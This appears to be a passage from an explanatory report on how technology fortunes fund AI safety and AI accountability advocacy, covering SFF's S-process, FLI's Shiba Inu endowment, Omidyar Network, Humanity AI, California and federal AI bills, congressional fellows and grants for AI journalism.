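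The people who evaluate applications use the list as a guide but don't have to follow it. In 2025, for example, they recommended $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, whose receiving charity is called Less Death. When a reader asked about a long-term spending plan, Tallinn answered in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had none and was quite uncertain how soon transformative AI would arrive.

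### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Applicants normally have to win a Speculation Grant, a fast grant from a "speculator", before their application is evaluated. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators. There were about 40 of them, with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, when Longterm Wiki saved SFF's description. SFF says over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can add an application without one, but this is rare.

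SFF and the donor then invite a panel of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Of the twelve on the 2025 panel, six sat on the main track, three on a "freedom" track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a "fairness" track concerned with using AI to help disempowered people. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, and they investigate some more closely.

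Each recommender estimates how valuable each additional dollar given to a group would be. In the 2021 version of the software, recommenders entered the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars the group could usefully spend, and the shape of the curve between them. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers. The donor enters how much he values deferring to each recommender.

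The software then simulates the spending. In 2021 it took the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 to the group where that recommender valued the next dollar most, until the money ran out.

Here is a simplified example with two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and three applicants. The donor has $600,000, lets each recommender direct half of it, and uses steps of $100,000. The numbers are the values that Ana and Ben place on each successive $100,000 a group receives, whoever directs it:

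| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 10, 7, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Research institute | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3, 0 |
| Newsroom | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 2, 0 |

The software takes six turns:

| Turn | Recommender | Next $100,000 goes to | Value to that recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Campaign group | 10 |
| 2 | Ben | Research institute | 9 |
| 3 | Ana | Campaign group | 7 |
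| 4 | Ben | Newsroom | 8 |
| 5 | Ana | Campaign group | 4 |
| 6 | Ben | Research institute | 6 |

The campaign group gets $300,000, the research institute $200,000 and the newsroom $100,000. Ben thinks the campaign group is worthless, but he cannot block its grant. If the software had averaged the two sets of values and picked the best six steps, each applicant would have received $200,000. The S-process therefore favours groups that one person strongly supports over groups that everyone mildly likes.

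The donor can now test other splits. If he lets Ben direct $400,000 and Ana $200,000, the newsroom gains $100,000 and the campaign group loses the same amount. If he gives Ana the $400,000 and Ben the $200,000, the grants are the same as under an equal split, because Ana's extra $100,000 goes to the research institute and replaces $100,000 from Ben.

The last case also shows how a recommender could manipulate the process. Ana likes the research institute, but as long as Ben has enough money, she can count on him to fund it. She could therefore rank it lower than she values it and keep all her money for the campaign group. Habryka, who helped design the S-process, told Chen that this is one reason for the donor to decide last. The donor can look at each recommender's reasoning and give less through anyone who seems to be doing this. He can also decide to give nothing.

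### Results of the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much a recommendation can depend on one track. The fund recommended $516,000 for Encode, an advocacy group founded by young people, including $504,000 from the freedom track. It recommended $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, with 97% from the same track.

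Two of the institute's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were recommenders that year on the main track, which provided only $46,000 of the institute's money. SFF's rules for the 2021 round barred recommenders from directing money to groups where they had a conflict of interest, and the 2025 figures are consistent with such a rule. But the rule offers limited protection, since a colleague on the panel can still direct money to the group.

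Tallinn was on the board of the Center for AI Safety in late 2023. In the 2024 round, SFF recommended $1.15 million of his money for the center and $1.62 million for its separate Action Fund. The panel was therefore assessing an organisation to which the donor had close ties, although a donor may lawfully support a charity he helps to govern.

Recommendations for the same advocacy group can change sharply from one year to the next. The 2024 amounts here come from Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024):

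| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |

Two of these groups received more partly because the overall round grew from $19.0 million to $34.3 million. The panel also changed, and SFF warns applicants that new recommenders may see their work differently. Groups that hire staff after a good year could have trouble paying them if their grant shrinks the next year.

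SFF tries to reduce this dependence with matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money from others. These made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations.

Tallinn's choices can also push the results far from SFF's plans. SFF expected recommenders on the freedom and fairness tracks to direct $2–4 million each, but the freedom track ended up with $14.0 million and the fairness track with $1.8 million. The published figures do not show how much of this gap came from Tallinn's trust in particular recommenders and how much from the recommenders' own values.

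The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets donors make grants that its process did not endorse, so he is also free to ignore the software. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes a second channel, the Initiative Committee, which began making grants in 2024 without taking applications.

SFF's managers also have power over funding because they set the conditions for entry. Habryka told Chen that in the 2026 round they blocked Speculation Grants to all advocacy organisations. He said about 25 groups had expected these grants, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. This was the main reason he gave for starting Lightcone Commons, his rival process. His account is one-sided, and Lightcone is an SFF grantee, recommended for $1.3 million in 2025. But if he is right, a few administrators delayed funding for the kind of work that Tallinn's priorities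 favour.

### FLI and the Shiba Inu gift

FLI's endowment began as Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency with a dog as its mascot. In August 2020 the coin's anonymous creator gave half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks. Buterin's fame made the gift good publicity, and the creator argued that the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not sell (Fortune, 2021).

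Buterin gave many of the coins away in 2021, after their price soared. He divided them between CryptoRelief, which funded Covid relief in India, and FLI, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*.

It was hard to say what the coins were worth. The India gift alone was 10% of the available supply, and the price fell by 33% after the gift, reducing its quoted value from about $1.1 billion to $760 million. Selling a large holding would normally push the price down further, so a charity could not count on receiving the quoted value.

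Published figures for FLI's part differ for this reason and others. FLI has valued the gift at about $665 million. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a news story on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, says that FLI sold its coins for roughly $500 million, but MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) attributes nearly $500 million to FLI and CryptoRelief together. The $665 million could be the coins' value when FLI received them and the $500 million what it sold them for, but if the second story is right, FLI's proceeds were smaller still. Even so, they were far more than the $10–25 million Buterin had expected FLI to cash out.

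A sum this large can support an organisation for a very long time. If FLI had invested $500 million at 4% a year, it would earn $20 million annually without spending any of the original sum. That is nearly three times what it gave in grants in 2025, although it also has to pay for staff and campaigns.

### Campaigning without the donor's consent

Once a donor completes a gift, it belongs to the charity, and the directors decide how to use it within the charity's stated purposes unless the donor reserved some rights. FLI does not need Buterin to renew a grant each year and has no dues-paying members who could leave in protest. The usual limits on US charities still apply, but FLI can organise petitions and public campaigns that do not ask for votes on particular bills.

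FLI has used this freedom to make demands that AI companies strongly dislike. In October 2025 it organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit developing AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

FLI has also helped to set up the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of FLI, also co-founded the coalition, and FLI sits on its steering committee alongside Omidyar Network. The coalition coordinates work on state, federal and international AI policy, and develops campaign messages that it has tested for how well they move people to act. One member, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was the largest AI grantee of Coefficient's Action Fund in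 2025, so groups with different funders are now campaigning together.

In March 2026, Buterin said publicly that he was no longer closely aligned with FLI because it had moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy on AI, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He also considered some of the safeguards under discussion too fragile to rely on, such as restrictions built into AI models and into tools for making biological material.

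According to Particle.news, he warned more broadly that large, well-funded lobbying could have unintended or authoritarian results, including pressure to ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He would rather support defensive technology, such as better cybersecurity and tools for detecting pandemics.

FLI's critics can fairly point out that Buterin, its largest donor, did not foresee this use of his gift, but that is weak evidence that FLI misused it. He had also expected the coins to raise a small fraction of what they did, and a group with hundreds of millions of dollars can reasonably plan differently from one with $25 million. The two sides mostly disagree about whether political campaigns or defensive technology would do more to make AI safe.

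### Who can say no?

| | Coefficient Giving | SFF | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a proposal early? | The investigator or senior staff | Speculators or SFF's managers | FLI's own staff and leaders |
| Whose support does it need? | Coefficient's leaders, then the donor | Usually one recommender with money to direct, then the donor | FLI's leaders |
| Can the donor refuse? | Yes, but almost never at the last stage | Yes, and he can cut the whole round to zero | No, Buterin's gift is complete |
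| What can a rejected group try? | Another donor whom Coefficient advises | A new panel in a later round | Other funders |

A controversial advocacy group faces the most obstacles at Coefficient, where an investigator, senior staff and the donor must all accept it. It has a better chance with SFF's recommenders because one enthusiast can outweigh several sceptics. But Tallinn can still remove the grant at the end, and SFF's managers may deny the group an early advance.

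FLI can run a campaign that would fail both tests. It is also the hardest of the three for a donor to correct. Moskovitz or Tallinn could decline the next grant if he disliked a campaign, while Buterin can only criticise FLI in public and give his remaining money to someone else.

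## What do Omidyar Network and the older foundations pay for?

Accountability groups draw on a largely separate set of donors. One of the most active is Omidyar Network, which gives away part of the fortune Pierre Omidyar made from eBay. Many others are foundations whose long-dead founders made their fortunes in cars, insurance or banking.

### Omidyar Network

Omidyar launched eBay in 1995 and became a billionaire when it went public three years later. He and his wife, Pam, set up Omidyar Network in 2004 as a private foundation combined with an LLC, so they could fund for-profit companies as well as non-profits. The LLC also lets them support 501(c)(4) groups and ballot initiatives, according to Omidyar Network's *Our Approach*. By late 2025, Omidyar Network had given non-profits $1.12 billion, Pluribus News reported.

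The couple also back several sister organisations, including Luminate, which works on civic participation, and Democracy Fund, which works on American government and elections. The Omidyar Group provides them with governance and guidance. Another initiative, the AI Collaborative, promotes AI regulation based on democratic values, according to The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants*. An advocacy group could therefore list two or three Omidyar funders and still depend on one couple.

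Omidyar Network's case for regulation is mainly about who makes the decisions. Michele Jawando, a civil rights lawyer and former Google executive, became its chief executive in April 2026. She told the Associated Press that safe AI shouldn't be "just one company's mantra", and that the real problem was the lack of a public framework for governing it. She also hated that most people felt the technology was happening to them. (The news agency takes money from Omidyar Network for its AI coverage, as it disclosed below the article.)

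This argument holds even if AI never becomes catastrophically dangerous, so it can justify work on price-fixing software as easily as work on bioweapons. Omidyar Network's interests are similarly broad. For example, its *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) is a letter supporting a California bill to protect public participation in government as AI spreads.

Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for work on generative AI. The recipients included:

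- the AI Now Institute, for policy research on oversight and the concentration of power in the tech industry
- Economic Security Project Action, for proposals on AI governance, including publicly provided AI systems
- the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the American union movement, to help workers tell legislators about their experience of AI
- Humane Intelligence, to expand its testing and auditing of AI systems

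Some of the $30 million was for venture capital funds that back companies using generative AI in areas such as medical diagnosis and chip design, so advocates received less than the full amount.

Omidyar Network put more than $10 million into California in the roughly 18 months to October 2025. The money went to private companies, research organisations and advocacy groups. Pluribus News named five recipients that work on legislation in Sacramento, the state capital: California Common Cause, Common Sense Media, Economic Security Project Action, TechEquity and Tech Oversight California. A tech industry lobbyist called Omidyar's grantees an echo chamber, while the grantees that Pluribus News reached described the support as vital.

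Omidyar Network also tries to influence policy in ways that are not tied to a particular bill. It joined the Kapor Foundation and a state science council to launch an academy that teaches California legislative staff about AI. It has supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

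### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten philanthropies launched Humanity AI and committed $500 million to it over five years. Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment.

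Each member has promised grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Security has a broad meaning here, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples.

Members of Humanity AI make some grants on their own, with input from the group, and others from a shared pool, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million of its own in *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced just over $18 million in pooled grants, about 4% of its $500 million commitment. If most of the rest passes through the members' own budgets, it will be hard to tell which grants they would have made anyway.

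The $18 million consisted of $8 million for a first group of grantees and $10 million for a later open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reported 12 first-round recipients. Seven of them received $500,000 each, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). They include AI Now, TechEquity, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists. Another $3 million, apparently part of the same $8 million, will pay for AI Civics, a programme that brings communities together in public libraries to discuss AI.

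Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call in September for projects led by the people AI affects, such as workers, artists, students and teachers. It covers education, labour and culture but leaves out democracy and security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* sets these conditions:

- The lead applicant must be a US-based 501(c)(3) charity, and the project must focus on communities in the United States. Individuals can apply through a charity that acts as their sponsor.
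- Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years.
- A project must help communities set rules for AI, build AI on their own terms or challenge AI that does not serve them.
- Projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote its adoption or carry out research are not eligible.
- Among projects that rely on AI models, those using open-weight or open-source models, which anyone can download, have priority.
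- Applications closed on 21 October 2026.

The $10 million could pay for as few as ten grants or as many as 133. The rule that a charity must lead each application is awkward for a programme that wants workers to lead, because US unions have a different tax status, 501(c)(5), and so would need a charity to head their applications. The rule also stops 501(c)(4) groups from leading, and a charity that wins a grant must still stay within its lobbying limits.

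Three weeks after the call opened, the OpenAI Foundation announced five times as much money for community groups. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 non-profits that will share $50 million, an average of about $307,000 each, to explore how AI could strengthen their work. They can choose any AI product or none. But a local group that wants to experiment with AI may now find more money at a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI than at one trying to reduce the power of AI companies.

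### The European AI & Society Fund

The European AI & Society Fund has supported European accountability groups since 2020. Its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million in 18 months, or roughly €560,000 per partner on average. It has awarded €13.6 million in total to organisations in 27 countries. Its grantees have campaigned for legal protection against discrimination and biometric surveillance, for safer chatbots for children, and against the spread of data centres.

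The partners sit on the European AI & Society Fund's steering committee and can join the groups that select grantees. The fund's website lists 17 partners. The eighteenth is probably the Dutch Postcode Lottery's foundation, which joined with €1 million, according to a separate announcement by the fund.

Many grantees also receive money from the partners directly. The European AI & Society Fund's survey of its grantees, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe* (2023), found that they relied heavily on Open Society Foundations, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate, especially for core costs such as salaries and rent. Through Luminate, the Omidyars are important to European advocacy as well as to California's.

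### How much of this is technology money?

This table sorts the members of both groups by the origin of their wealth:

| Origin of the wealth | Humanity AI | European AI & Society Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, software and the internet | Omidyar Network (eBay), Kapor (Lotus software), Mozilla (search deals for the Firefox browser), Packard (Hewlett-Packard) | AI Collaborative and Luminate (eBay), Mozilla, Hewlett (Hewlett-Packard) |
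| Finance and insurance | MacArthur (insurance), Mellon (banking and industry), Lumina (student loans), Siegel (a hedge fund) | MacArthur, Open Society (hedge funds), Compagnia di San Paolo (banking) |
| Cars and engineering | Ford | Ford, Mott (General Motors), Bosch |
| Tobacco and electricity | Doris Duke | None |
| Shops and wholesale trade | None | Oak (duty-free shops), Porticus (C&A clothing), Mercator (Metro) |
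| Public donations and lotteries | None | Fondation de France, King Baudouin, Postcode Lottery |
| Other | None | Adessium, Limelight |

Technology money funds four of Humanity AI's ten members, or five if the Siegel Family Endowment is included, since David Siegel's hedge fund, Two Sigma, trades with computer models. In Europe the count is four of 18, including two Omidyar organisations. These counts are a crude measure because the announcements don't show how much each member gives, and Omidyar Network may well give more to AI work than some richer members.

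Even so, this funding base is much broader than AI safety's. Humanity AI would keep most of its members if Omidyar Network left, while Moskovitz's money alone probably made up more than half of AI safety grants in 2025. Many of the older foundations also have no living founder to veto a controversial grant, so their trustees decide.

Mozilla is the least typical foundation in this group. Its policy director, Udbhav Tiwari, told the US Senate that it is both a non-profit and a technology company. Most of its income has come from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox and also develops some of the most powerful AI models. Some of the money for AI accountability groups therefore comes indirectly from a company they want regulated.

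The source of a foundation's wealth is also a poor guide to its current investments. The Ford Foundation, which has $16 billion and was built on old industrial wealth, bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. Omidyar Network joined the purchase with $1.5 million.

### Comparison with the AI safety donors

AI safety donors have far more money. Manifund counted $566 million from them in 2025, more than Humanity AI has promised over five years. Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety and related risks in 2025. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a single research organisation, was 20 times Humanity AI's first pooled round.

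The gap in advocacy spending is probably much smaller, because most safety grants pay for research and training. Coefficient's advocacy grants, narrowly defined, came to perhaps $34 million in 2025. Humanity AI's members could match that with about a third of their average annual commitment, although they also intend to support schools, artists and journalism. Neither set of donors publishes a total for advocacy, so it is uncertain which spends more.

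Coefficient mainly wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so it pays specialists to study how AI systems fail and how governments could control them. Humanity AI wants more people to have power over AI, so its money reaches librarians, teachers and artists, who seldom appear in Coefficient's AI portfolio. Its open call excludes projects that are mainly research.

The policies differ in a similar way. Tallinn favours speed limits and off-switches. In 2025, California's governor signed nine bills that Omidyar Network had endorsed (Omidyar Network, 2025), but only one, SB 53, deals mainly with catastrophic risk. Others limit algorithmic price-fixing, require warning labels on social media and labels on AI-generated content, and bar defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

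### When they have worked together and when they have not

SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, divided the funders in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against critical harms and give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause them. Mozilla (2024) objected in a joint letter with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They argued that nobody could responsibly certify how other people would use a model, just as a word processor's maker cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. They also feared that the bill's threshold for computing power would soon cover universities and start-ups.

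After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) urged Governor Newsom to pursue alternatives, and he vetoed the bill. The two sides did not divide neatly into safety and accountability groups. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action, an Omidyar grantee. EleutherAI, which opposed the bill, had received grants from both Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network.

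The disagreement was largely about open models. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall or disable every copy, which worries people who fear catastrophic misuse. Mozilla sees open models as a check on the largest companies, because outside researchers can inspect them and smaller firms can build on them. The issue came up again in 2026, when Mozilla objected to part of a bill amending California's AI Transparency Act. Mozilla claimed that this part conflicted with open-source licences, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter written to rebut that claim.

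SB 53, passed in 2025, brought many of the groups together. It set safety and transparency duties for leading AI developers, protected whistleblowers, and laid out plans for a public computing service called CalCompute. When the governor signed it, Omidyar Network (2025) thanked Encode, which receives money through SFF, and five groups that Omidyar Network itself funds. A month later Omidyar Network (2025) endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which would require major developers to plan against dangers such as bioweapons.

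Omidyar Network went further in June 2026, when Deb, its head of policy, supported a voluntary system in which California would set goals for safety and privacy and accredited experts would check whether AI systems met them (Deb, 2026, *SB 813 (McNerney) California AI Standards and Safety Commission*). Independent checks of this kind are also popular with safety groups.

The strongest alliance has been against federal efforts to block state AI laws. When the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws in 2025, Omidyar Network credited Common Sense Media and other accountability groups, along with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which receives money from Coefficient's Action Fund.

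A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, tested the alliance in June 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits, but would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. The advocacy group Demand Progress organised a letter opposing the bill from more than 130 groups (*130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). The signers of Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) include AI Now, TechEquity, several unions and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against the ban on state laws, ArcaMax reported.

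The groups disagreed about the rest of the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the audits, while Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill traded away state protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

A narrower bill could therefore split the opponents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) considers a version that would replace only the state laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI. Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI safety, expected an overwhelming majority of the safety community to support it or stay neutral, and thought some other opponents, such as child safety advocates, might do the same. Groups such as Tech Oversight, which object to any federal ceiling on state rules, would have much less reason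 to accept it.

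## What has the money made possible, and is the result manufactured?

Groups that depend on technology fortunes have placed specialists in Congress, sponsored state laws, paid for reporting and helped investigate an AI company. Supporters of this funding say nobody else would have paid for the work in time. Critics say a few rich people have bought the appearance of a public movement.

### The case for private money

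The political theorist Rob Reich, in *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* (2016), defends foundations, although he begins by treating them as a threat. He describes them as plutocratic voices that answer to almost nobody, follow their donors' wishes in perpetuity and receive generous tax subsidies. But he argues that because they answer to so few people, they can run social policy experiments for much longer than politicians facing elections or companies facing investors.

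Reich calls this the discovery argument. Replying to critics in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, he gave two reasons why foundations might do some of this work better than public agencies. First, politicians find it harder to punish a foundation than a public agency for backing something unpopular. The US Senate had recently passed a bill to defund nearly all the political science research that the National Science Foundation supported. Second, foundations cost the public less, since private assets pay for most of what they do, even after counting the tax subsidy.

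An experiment must eventually win public approval. In a July 2026 debate, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Reich said that successful projects "audition for public legitimacy", often before a legislature that can adopt them on a larger scale. His opponent was Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which funds the magazine.

Berger thinks a billionaire's giving is much like anyone else's, an attempt to act on a personal idea of the good that needs no special public justification. He also thinks donors should do more than experiment, because governments and markets neglect people who can neither vote nor pay, such as poor people abroad who would benefit from a malaria vaccine. Reich replied that he too has ideas about schools while exercising, but that Bill Gates can turn his into a pilot programme. He considers that a form of power and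 doesn't see why taxpayers should subsidise it.

On AI, Berger's argument is mostly about speed. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI guardrails were a natural job for philanthropy because government would not move as fast and companies should not regulate themselves. The US and British governments have set up AI safety institutes, but the institutes have struggled to keep staff. Donors can pay for technical expertise before regulators are ready to use it, and regulators can later hire the experts.

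Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when many people thought the subject was weird. Its staff saw a low probability of a very large effect. This resembles the long-range bets that Reich wants foundations to make.

Campaigning for a law is a harder case. Reich warned in the debate that the danger of plutocratic influence grows as donors try to change public policy. He had earlier accepted policy ideas from foundations if citizens and officials came to approve of them, but that approval means much less if the donor has also influenced the people giving it. Donors to AI groups now help pay for congressional staff, journalists and election campaigns, so approval of the policies they support is not entirely independent of their money.

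### Fellows in Congress

In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a non-profit that places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. A 1970 law allows such arrangements.

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico found more than a dozen of the programme's fellows working on AI or biosecurity. Three worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation. A fourth had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies need a licence to develop advanced AI. Others worked for congressional committees and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

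Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies, or write laws that could conceivably benefit their backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and critics believed that licences would protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about secrecy. He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its connection to the fellows, and he wanted full disclosure of where they came from.

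Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship didn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or choose which congressional offices they joined. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. It also denied that financial gain motivated its donors, and argued that licensing would burden the richest AI companies most.

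The record on screening is mixed. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

The money's role in putting these people in their jobs is easy to establish, but tying it to a law is much harder. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research, and the committee later hired that person full-time. Congress has not adopted the licensing system that worried critics in 2023.

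Some of these offices might have found a fellow elsewhere. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science run similar programmes, and both Horizon and Open Philanthropy defended themselves by pointing to them. Zwetsloot said that government should ideally employ its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. Until it does, Congress could answer Skaggs's objection by publishing who pays each fellow. Stretton's is harder to answer, because a funder with an interest in AI policy would have to pay for fellows who worked on something else.

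Open Philanthropy probably had more influence through think tanks. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott said he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and in September he testified to a Senate panel. Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of AI. RAND denied that funders could influence its conclusions. Even if that is right, the grants led to more research on risks that Open Philanthropy cared about, which probably made senators more likely to hear about those risks.

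### State AI laws

SB 53, California's 2025 safety law for leading AI developers, is a good test of what donor-backed groups can achieve. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the California arm of Economic Security Project Action sponsored it, which in California means they brought the idea to a legislator and campaigned for it.

Encode, which SFF helps fund, and Economic Security Project Action, an Omidyar grantee, had also sponsored SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They had funders both times, so money alone cannot explain why they lost in 2024 and won the next year. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in their 2025 report they favoured transparency and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, drew on the report for SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it.

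The donors can fairly take credit for keeping experienced sponsors funded after a defeat. A group that relied on public donations might not have returned with a new bill within months. The veto and the academics' report did more than the donors to narrow the law's content.

In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The Californian campaign may therefore have had some benefit in New York too, although the RAISE Act had its own sponsors and supporters.

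Omidyar Network also counts signed bills as evidence of success. "A very immediate metric of success is how many bills we can get signed," its head of policy, Anamitra Deb, told Pluribus News. These are the results for Omidyar Network and three groups it funds:

| Organisation | Bills supported in California in 2025 | Signed into law |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | 7 | 6 |
| California Common Cause's technology initiative | 12 | 4 |
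| Common Sense Media | 2 | 1 |
| Omidyar Network | 17, of which it later dropped 1 | 9 |

The Tech Oversight Project won 86% of the time and California Common Cause's initiative 33%, though both rely on Omidyar Network. The difference probably reflects which bills they chose. A group can raise its success rate by supporting popular bills that would have passed anyway, and several groups can claim credit for the same law. Common Sense Media lost on a bill to restrict AI companions for children but won on one about social media warning labels.

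Counting bills is also hard to reconcile with Reich's defence of foundations. In the Asterisk debate he said that demands for quick, measurable results undermine foundations' ability to take long-term risks. A donor who judges grantees by how many bills are signed this year gives them a reason to avoid difficult ones, including bills like SB 1047 that fail but prepare the way for a later law.

Omidyar Network's grants also reach beyond California. Its 2023 tax filing lists money for Public Citizen, which has written model legislation on political deepfakes for states to copy. Omidyar Network also contributes to a pooled fund that gave $2.4 million to 18 youth-led groups in 2025, an average of about $133,000 each. Some of these groups work in state legislatures. A grant of that size can pay for one or two staff members, which matters a good deal to a small group but gives a donor little control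 over a legislature.

### Grants for AI journalism

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit close to the AI safety movement, pledged to spend $10 million on AI reporting by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The center describes this as a minimum and will use it to fund newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

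The first $480,000 of the Tarbell Center's $10 million fund for AI journalism goes to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the US public broadcaster NPR, presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will receive another $250,000 for a desk covering how AI affects politics, money and power. Most later grants should be between $50,000 and $500,000. The new fund is about 25 times as large as the center's grants over the previous four years, which totaled about $400,000 and went mostly to individual reporters, in amounts of no more than $20,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

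The center also trains journalists for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine months. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review among past hosts.

Nearly all the center's money comes from two donors whose grantees these journalists may have to cover. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $26.0 million in grants to the center since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. The center says it keeps donors out of its own work and stays out of the editorial decisions of the newsrooms it funds. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said the center had not interfered when it previously worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

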